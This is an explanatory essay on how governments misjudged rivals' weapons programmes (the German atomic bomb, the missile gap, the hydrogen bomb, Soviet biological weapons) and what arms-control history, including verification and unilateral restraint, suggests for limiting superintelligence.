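American scientists misjudged a rival's weapons in 1942, when they hurried to beat a German atomic bomb project that barely existed. To show such a mistake, historians have to find out what the rival was really doing, which usually takes a lost war, a new way of spying or the collapse of a state. Germany's defeat, the first spy satellites and the end of the Soviet Union have let historians check what governments believed about four weapons: the German atomic bomb, Soviet long-range missiles, the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons.

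### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. According to HistoryNet, German physicists began uranium research two years before the Americans, and Germany quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for reactors. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American reactor research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready.

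Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had seen no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that German scientists knew what he knew, and that Germany would therefore do what he wanted the United States to do. He was right about what they knew, but the United States overestimated the German programme. Just as the Americans moved from research to building a bomb, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and kept only a modest reactor project. They also underestimated the American programme, because they thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed.

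British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no progress. But Leslie Groves, the general in charge of America's Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that repeated reports of German uranium supplies "must be explained away" before the Allies could safely disregard the danger.

Groves also sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing Allied armies. They searched laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 they found papers in Strasbourg that led their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, to conclude that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Years later Goudsmit called this evidence irrefutable, as the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* recounts.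 He was less certain at the time, and Wellerstein finds that Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had captured the German scientists and their equipment in spring 1945.

The standard Groves set was very hard to meet, but it followed from the stakes. If a government thinks that facing a rival's bomb without its own would be 100 times worse than the cost of building one, it should build whenever it puts the chance of a rival bomb above 1%, so intelligence that lowers its estimate from 50% to 5% would not change the decision.

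By late 1944, though, the Manhattan Project no longer depended on fear of Germany. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that the programme's emphasis would change if the target were Japan. Officials wanted a weapon that could help end the war, and they had already spent most of what became a $2 billion budget. After it became clear that there was no race, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and he may have had other reasons too. In August 1945 the United States killed more than 100,000 people by dropping two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious bomb programme either.

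### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and that October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States was. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting about his rockets.

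American agencies disagreed about the size of the Soviet missile force. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what each had predicted the year before. In September 1961, after a year of photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies issued a new joint estimate, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). A later American estimate, in another State Department document, found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM, the SS-6, on only four launchers at one site, though it may also have been able to fire a few from its test range.

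| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, dissenting in September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later finding | 4, not counting the test range | |

The Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs and wanted more of them, gave the highest figures both times. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the number of Soviet ICBMs more accurately, so the American errors came from analysts' assumptions as well as poor information.

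The agencies were wrong about how fast the Soviet Union would build ICBMs, but they may have been right about what it wanted. According to the September estimate, Soviet leaders were waiting for a better missile because the SS-6 was too cumbersome to deploy widely, but they still wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. By mid-1964, according to the later estimate, they had between 205 and 235. The agencies had also been right about Soviet medium-range missiles, which had about 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Western Europe.

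The mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted about four years. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that official estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributes the crisis to how strongly Soviet tests and space flights impressed everyone from analysts to the public. The CIA was partly defending its own work, but Kennedy and Khrushchev did have their own reasons to talk about a gap.

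The Kennedy administration knew by late 1961 that the United States was well ahead, yet it went on to approve a force of 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. In October 1961 it announced that America had the stronger nuclear force. The following year Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of American cities, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviet land-based missile force overtook the American one in 1969, according to *A perilous sense of security*, an essay by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner blamed "worst-case analysis", backed by selective leaks of secret information, for helping to drive the arms race. The American build-up gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more ICBMs, though it would probably have built hundreds anyway.

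### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American officials and scientists had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date, according to Houghton's dissertation on atomic intelligence. The surprise started a secret argument in Washington about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion fuel and can release hundreds of times as much energy.

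The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the US government on atomic energy, opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members at the meeting agreed, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer. Six of them wanted the United States to commit unconditionally never to build it. The six argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that America's atomic bombs would be a sufficient reply if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb.

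The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in a pledge. They thought this could work even without inspectors, because instruments would very probably detect a test in another country. President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950 and ordered work to continue.

The majority had written that it was "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb within ten years. But a Soviet team had been studying the idea since June 1948, as the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* describes. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. So the advisers probably underestimated their rival, though we can't tell what harm the mistake would have done, because Truman did not take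 their advice.

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet team in 1948 and later became a famous dissident. In his memoirs, he wrote that he believed Stalin's government would have seen a renunciation by Truman as either a trick or a sign of stupidity, and would have kept developing its own bomb in both cases.

Sakharov knew the Soviet weapons programme from the inside, but he was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, and he was writing decades later. The early start of the Soviet study supports his view. But the Soviet government ordered its designers to build a hydrogen bomb less than a month after Truman's announcement, which suggests that the American decision at least sped up the Soviet programme. Sakharov also did not think every American offer was bound to fail. In 1967 he urged Soviet leaders to take the Americans at their word on their proposal to limit missile defences.

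Even if Sakharov was right about Stalin, the advisers may have been right about American policy, because the majority's case did not depend on Soviet restraint. Herbert York argues in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that their advice was basically correct. York had directed one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, so he did not oppose such weapons on principle. The dates give him some support. In November 1952 the United States tested an ordinary fission bomb that was more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953. If it had started an all-out effort only after detecting that Soviet test, it would have had 27 months before the Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb. The actual American effort took 33 months from Truman's order to the first full test, so the United States might have finished about half a year behind, protected in the meantime by a large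 stock of atomic bombs.

Fermi and Rabi could accept discovering a violation late because their country could still retaliate. Anyone applying their reasoning to superintelligence would have to show that a state that held back would have similar protection. Hunter Ash objected that retaliation might be impossible once a rival had built a superintelligence.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. Over the next few years the United States destroyed its stocks and converted its weapons laboratories and factories to other work. One influence on the decision was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who told Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger that an American programme would pioneer a technology that other states could then copy. This was a reason to end the programme regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

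Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. Its draft provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed this when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971.

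That programme eventually employed about 60,000 people and cost close to $1 billion in 1990 alone, according to The New York Review of Books. Soviet scientists developed plague and anthrax bacteria that resisted antibiotics. They also made large amounts of smallpox virus after the world had eradicated the disease and stopped vaccinating children against it. Some claims about what the programme produced come from a single defector, and experts doubt a few of them, but nobody outside the Russian government seriously disputes its enormous scale.

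Western governments were slow to find out about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Soviet authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat, as Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. The programme remained largely hidden until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, but Russia has since resumed denying it.

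The delay arose partly because Western experts assumed the Russians shared their view of the weapons. Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence officer who helped question Pasechnik, told PBS that people commonly thought the Russians wouldn't develop biological weapons because the Americans had given them up as useless.

#### What Soviet officials believed

Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek became deputy head of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian half of the programme, and later moved to the United States. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement" (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). He and his colleagues thought the Americans had only hidden their work better.

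American intelligence helped create this belief by using double agents after 1969 to feed Moscow false reports that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, think these reports may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News. Raymond Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the Americans had been "a little too clever".

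Soviet officers also seem to have assumed that American publications worked like Soviet ones. In 1970 a US Army journal printed an article on "ethnic weapons", meaning diseases that would affect only some populations. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that such an article in the Soviet Union would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers probably took it as a sign of American policy.

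The expansion also had motives other than fear of the United States. Some generals may have wanted the weapons for a war with China. Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetics. Soviet leaders had suppressed the subject for decades, and Ovchinnikov reportedly said that they would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". American companies have similarly used the Chinese threat to win support for things they wanted anyway.

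It is unclear whether Soviet leaders believed the story that the United States was cheating. Alibek and Handelman argue that they must have known it was false, since Soviet intelligence was very good and had found no real evidence. Zilinskas agrees that the heads of the intelligence services would have known, but thinks they may not have told the decision-makers. The relevant documents are still secret. If the leaders knew, they were exploiting a rival's restraint, as the deterrence model predicts. If they did not, they broke the treaty partly out of fear of an American programme that no longer existed.

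In either case, Nixon's renunciation was sincere but didn't reassure them. By Kydd's reasoning it was a weak signal, because a hostile state with thousands of nuclear warheads would also have lost little by giving up biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Even a thorough visit couldn't have ruled out secret work elsewhere, and Soviet officials claimed that the Americans had moved their secret work into universities and private companies.

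A later inspection changed Alibek's mind but not his government's policy. In December 1991 he toured four American sites with a Soviet delegation. At a former weapons plant in Arkansas he found a dusty floor and a notebook dated 1973, and he became convinced that the Americans had ended their weapons programme. A colonel in the delegation was less trusting and made their bus stop so he could climb a water tower to check what it was. When they got home, Alibek's superior attached to their report a summary claiming that they had found proof of an American weapons programme.

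The West's mistake let the Soviet Union violate the convention for some 17 years and left Western populations poorly protected against diseases that Soviet scientists were turning into weapons. Nixon may still have been right to stop the American programme. The Soviet Union never used these weapons against the West, and the United States could still have answered an attack with nuclear weapons. Meselson admitted in an interview for PBS's *Plague War* that some states had gone ahead with biological weapons, but he thought many more would have had vigorous programmes if the United States had continued.

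### How common such errors are

Two of these overestimates, of the German bomb and of Soviet missiles, fed races against rivals who were far behind. The main underestimate, of Soviet biological weapons, let the Soviet Union cheat on a vast scale. The Allies took about two and a half years to find out that there was no German bomb, and belief in the missile gap lasted about four, but Western governments needed 17 years and a defector to learn the extent of the Soviet biological programme. Germ weapons factories are harder to identify from satellite photographs than missile sites because they look much like vaccine factories.

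Projection contributed to both overestimates and underestimates of rivals' weapons programmes. Compton expected Germany to want a bomb because he wanted one, and Western experts expected the Soviet Union to give up biological weapons because their own governments had. The charge of projection made against hawks can therefore also apply to people who hope for restraint.

Four cases can't tell us how often governments get their rivals wrong. They are famous because the mistakes were large, and correct estimates attract much less attention. For example, the estimate that corrected the missile gap also confirmed what the agencies already believed about medium-range missiles. The list also leaves out any weapons programme that a state has successfully hidden, so underestimates are probably more common than the known cases suggest. Three of the four cases involve the Soviet Union, and none involves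 China.

Still, American intelligence made both kinds of error about Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American agencies had thought. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because its agencies believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme, but it found no stockpiles. The first mistake probably contributed to the second, because analysts who had missed one secret programme were anxious not to miss another.

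## What arms control history shows about restraint between enemies

In May 1972 American aircraft mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Less than three weeks later President Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow that limited both countries' missile forces. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 while observing limits on battleships that it had agreed with Britain and the United States. Although these governments were not peaceful and had little trust in each other, they accepted limits because each thought it gained from limiting the other and would notice serious cheating in time to respond.

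Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call arms control the exception in relations between states. They list 44 attempts at it, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Six failed, three were short-lived, and three more collapsed after the Cold War. Nobody knows whether three of the ancient rules were obeyed. The other 29 attempts worked at least in part.

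The two-thirds figure is a poor measure of how well arms control works, because the list leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit and gives a ban on weapons on the moon the same weight as limits on nuclear missiles. It also rates the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful, despite the Soviet Union's enormous secret programme.

In their survey, Scharre and Lamberth argue that states will limit a weapon if its horrors or dangers seem to outweigh its military value, and that military value usually matters most. Limits are more likely to hold if the rule is simple, soldiers can obey it in battle, each side can see what the other is doing, and only a few states have to agree. Whether the agreement is legally binding makes little difference.

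In wartime, governments hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. At first, Hitler did not order attacks on British cities, because he expected Britain to bomb German ones in return. Then German crews bombed central London by mistake, and Britain retaliated. A limit that rests only on fear of reprisal can therefore end by accident.

Rules that allow a weapon but restrict its use have mostly failed. Between the world wars, treaties required submarines to warn merchant ships before sinking them and to provide for the crews' safety. But a submarine that surfaced to warn a ship was easy to ram or shell, and the ship could radio the submarine's position to the nearest warship. Germany told its navy to follow the rules on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but began loosening them within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack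 on Pearl Harbor. A rule that permitted autonomous weapons but restricted their targets could fail in the same way if obeying it put a side at a disadvantage.

### When inspectors see too much

An arms race leaves both sides poorer, and often neither becomes much stronger relative to the other. Two rivals should therefore prefer a deal that gives them the same result without the expense. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom make such deals. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain it, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side's inspectors look anywhere.

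Their explanation is that inspectors also see things unrelated to the deal. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns what else is there and how well the base is defended. So inspection has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it has found.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a deal gives a state benefits worth 10, which it loses if the other side discovers that it has cheated. Cheating costs 1 and has a 20% chance of quickly producing a weapon worth 40, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. If the cheating succeeds, the state reveals its weapon and the other side finds out. If it fails, the other side still finds out with probability *d*, which rises with the amount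 of inspection. The expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*), or 2 + 8*d*, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once *d* reaches 62.5%.

Now suppose the deal is worth 50 to the inspecting state, while breaking it and attacking would be worth 30 if the inspectors had learned nothing. If each extra ten percentage points of detection also reveal secrets that make an attack worth 2.5 more, the inspecting state will prefer to attack once *d* passes 80%. Any level of inspection that puts *d* between 62.5% and 80% would support a deal. But if each ten points made an attack worth 4 more, the maximum would fall to 50%, below the 62.5% minimum, and no level of inspection would suit both states. A more tempting weapon could also rule out a deal by raising the minimum. If the weapon were worth 50 rather than 40, *d* would have to be at least 87.5%, which is above even the 80% maximum.

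This calculation doesn't depend on trust. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always make a deal, even over a decisive weapon that one side could build quickly and the other could not match. A state that was certain to be caught at once would get no more of a head start than it would have had without a deal. This partly answers Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called a treaty on superintelligence fanciful because the gains from cheating would be so large. But it requires nearly perfect inspection that exposes nothing else, which no great power has ever arranged.

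Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To convince Washington that it had suspended them, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons to inspectors. That office also guarded Saddam, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to get him overthrown. When he obstructed the inspectors, senior American officials took it as evidence that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman think there would have been no war in 2003 without this conflict between openness and safety. That may be too strong, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

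If the theory is right, states should mostly limit things they can watch from outside, and accept inspectors only where the inspectors would learn little besides whether the state is complying. The main agreements between great powers broadly fit this prediction.

| Agreement | Main limit | How states checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and press reports | Expired in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
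| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | No use of gas or germ weapons in war | Victims would know | Largely held on European battlefields in the Second World War |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Remote instruments | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 200 interceptors each, later 100 | Satellites | United States left in 2002 |
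| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Ran for its planned five years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | Ended in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No chemical weapons at all | Inspectors | In force, with violations |

### Battleships and poison gas

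The Washington treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons. The five governments wanted to avoid a race that would exhaust them all. They did without inspectors because battleships took years to build in open yards. Coe and Vaynman report that the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another".

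The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and France would not accept limits without inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

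Competition also moved into cruisers, whose numbers the 1922 treaty had not limited. Japan resented its smaller share, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would let the treaty lapse two years later. The limits had saved the five powers much money for 14 years, but they had not made Japan less willing to fight. Japan's exit shows that an ambitious state can keep a treaty while it is useful and then leave legally.

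An international ban of 1899 did not stop Germany from using poison gas in the First World War. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. It argued that the ban covered only gas in projectiles, whereas its troops had opened canisters by hand. Scharre and Lamberth think Germany hurried partly because it feared that France would use gas first, and that mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to this fear. By 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead.

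In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used it in battle. Scharre and Lamberth argue that commanders held back because they had learned that gas would not win a battle between well-equipped armies and that the enemy would respond with gas. Moral scruples do not explain the restraint, since Germany murdered people in gas chambers on a vast scale and Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded.

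Fear of retaliation probably mattered more than doubts about whether gas was useful. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, and neither victim could retaliate with gas. Overestimating the enemy may also have encouraged German restraint. German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which the Allies did not have, but they reportedly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too.

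### Nuclear tests and missiles

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted almost three years, although no treaty required it and President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made, at roughly 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. The Soviet Union must have been preparing during the talks, and many Americans concluded that a rival could use an informal pause to get ready in secret.

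Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled over underground tests, which could look like small earthquakes on monitoring instruments. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union, which suspected espionage, would allow no more than three. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban only the tests they could detect from a distance. The treaty cut radioactive fallout sharply, but it did not stop the development of new weapons, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

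According to Coe and Vaynman, better satellite surveillance made the next limits possible. An American proposal to freeze missile forces failed in 1964, but a similar one succeeded in 1972, after surveillance had improved. The SALT I agreement froze the number of ICBM launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The ABM Treaty let each side defend two sites with 100 interceptors at each, and an amendment two years later reduced this to one site. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But they could use satellites to count only silos, not the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I didn't limit warheads. Both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing.

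The United States and the Soviet Union could sign the ABM Treaty out of self-interest. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration used the treaty to seek stability and disarmament, but also advantage over the Soviet Union. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds that both superpowers worried about challenges to their joint dominance and used arms control partly to contain them. In 2001, the United States announced that it would leave the treaty because it wanted defences against North Korea and Iran.

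The INF Treaty went further by destroying weapons and letting in inspectors. Intermediate-range missiles travelled on trucks that could move at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed to monitor one production plant with a sensor. It could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing how other missiles worked. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence.

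By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Both countries had also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

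The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that many states will accept inspectors at once. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major non-nuclear ones since 1945, this convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has collapsed. The convention's inspectors visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites, under rules that let the owners protect trade secrets. Scharre and Lamberth report that by 2022 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 99% of declared stocks. The United States destroyed the last of these stocks in July 2023.

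States that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention could still hide weapons they did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using gas against its own people. They could not retaliate, and neither could the Ethiopians and Chinese who were gassed in the 1930s. The convention has worked better between states that could punish each other.

### When one side goes first

Some rivals have held back without an agreement and waited to see what the other would do. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for this called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the rival to respond in kind without insisting on it. It would choose steps that the rival could check and that left it able to retaliate, and would take larger ones if the rival responded. If the rival tried to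 take advantage, the state would resist, then later return to making concessions.

Osgood's caution has a drawback, because by Andrew Kydd's reasoning about reassurance, a state that gives up almost nothing persuades nobody. Osgood relied on a series of steps to be convincing together, but that takes time, which a government in a fast-moving race may think it doesn't have.

In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the test ban followed eight weeks later. The speech probably helped, but the two governments had been negotiating for years and had been badly frightened by the Cuban missile crisis the previous October.

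Mikhail Gorbachev's test moratorium had less success. On 6 August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the pause several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration kept testing and exploded more than 20 devices before the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. American officials wanted to develop new warheads, doubted they could verify a complete ban and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished its own series of tests.

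Gorbachev had done much of what Osgood recommended. Washington seems to have preferred a world where both sides tested to one where neither did, so this wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance could not have changed that preference. The seismometers did at least show that Moscow would accept foreign monitors, a year before it agreed to the INF inspections.

In 1991 a unilateral first step by the United States led the Soviet Union to reciprocate. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. By some estimates, the two sides withdrew about 17,000 weapons, without a treaty or inspections.

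Washington and Moscow could move so fast because neither much wanted its short-range nuclear weapons any more. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe, had dissolved in July 1991, which left many short-range warheads without a plausible target. In August hardliners in Moscow had attempted a coup, and both governments worried about who would control thousands of small warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, but without inspectors there was no agreed way to settle the matter.

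A more recent Russian offer got no formal answer. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. It refused inspections but said it would keep to the limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In September 2025 it offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired, again without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no formal reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

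New START expired on 5 February 2026, so the United States and Russia, the two states with the longest practice in limiting each other, now have no binding limits on their nuclear forces. Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but the two countries were not negotiating one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The Moscow Times (2026) reported that they did agree, within hours of the expiry, to restore high-level military talks that had stopped in 2021. By September, the United States, Russia and China were all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons, according to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

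### Why nobody controlled the bomb

All these nuclear agreements came after the superpowers had built the weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous atomic work and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, much as some Chinese experts now see American calls to slow AI. They think the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

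In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Rendall asks why the great powers built the bomb and never got rid of it. According to Rendall's summary in a forum post, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed at first about whether the bomb threatened humanity's survival. President Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defence around nuclear weapons and could not easily give them up.

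Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but make any that occur far worse. Disaster is unlikely in any given year, so leaders who serve for a few years enjoy the protection and leave most of the risk to later generations. Their successors face the same choice. Rendall thinks AI could follow the same pattern if each new model brings large benefits and only a small chance of catastrophe.

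If the argument is right, hostility between Washington and Moscow was not the only obstacle in 1946. Even two friendly governments might have kept the bomb if they thought it was useful and the danger remote. By the same reasoning, a limit on superintelligence would be easier to agree before armies and economies depend on it, but governments are least likely to agree at that stage on how dangerous it is.

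### Did states only give up what they did not need?

Sceptics explain the successes by saying that rivals limit weapons they don't much want. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree, since many of the bans in their survey cover weapons of little military value. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible when the United States wants stability and its opponents want to overturn it. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) applies this argument to AI, claiming that Beijing favours limits because it intends to cheat while American law makes American companies comply. The paper compares China with the Soviet Union and with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles.

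The Soviet biological programme shows that states can cheat on arms control agreements on a vast scale. Versailles is a less clear case, because the victors imposed it on a defeated Germany that gained little by complying. Coe and Vaynman find that even the French, who were inclined to be strict, thought intrusive inspections worked while they lasted, and that the British grew worried as inspectors withdrew in the 1920s. Their account may overstate how well the inspections worked, since Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. Still, both examples are stronger evidence against limits that nobody can check than against limits in general.

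States have also limited weapons they valued, so the claim that they give up only useless ones doesn't fit the whole record either. In 1922 they limited battleships, which admirals regarded as the main measure of naval power, and in 1972 they limited intercontinental missiles, the core of the Soviet nuclear force. In the 1960s experts expected 25 to 30 countries to have the bomb within a few decades, but only nine have it today. Some of the others went without it because they had American protection or faced heavy pressure, so states can forgo even a very useful weapon if they get something in return.

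In each of these cases, though, the great powers kept enough weapons to defend themselves. They capped battleships at a fixed ratio but kept many in service. After the INF Treaty, both superpowers could still hit the same targets with other nuclear weapons. No great power has voluntarily given up an irreplaceable weapon that it believed would decide a war. There is therefore no precedent for forgoing superintelligence if one believes it would be such a weapon. The precedents for restraint are better if one expects AI to bring a large but temporary advantage.

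Among arms control agreements, the 1963 test ban comes closest to limiting something that harmed the countries doing it. Atmospheric tests helped weapons designers, but their fallout reached the testing countries' own people, and American scientists found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The American and Soviet governments therefore had a reason to stop that didn't depend on liking or trusting each other. But people had evidence of the harm before the treaty, whereas governments would have to limit superintelligence before anyone had lost control of one.

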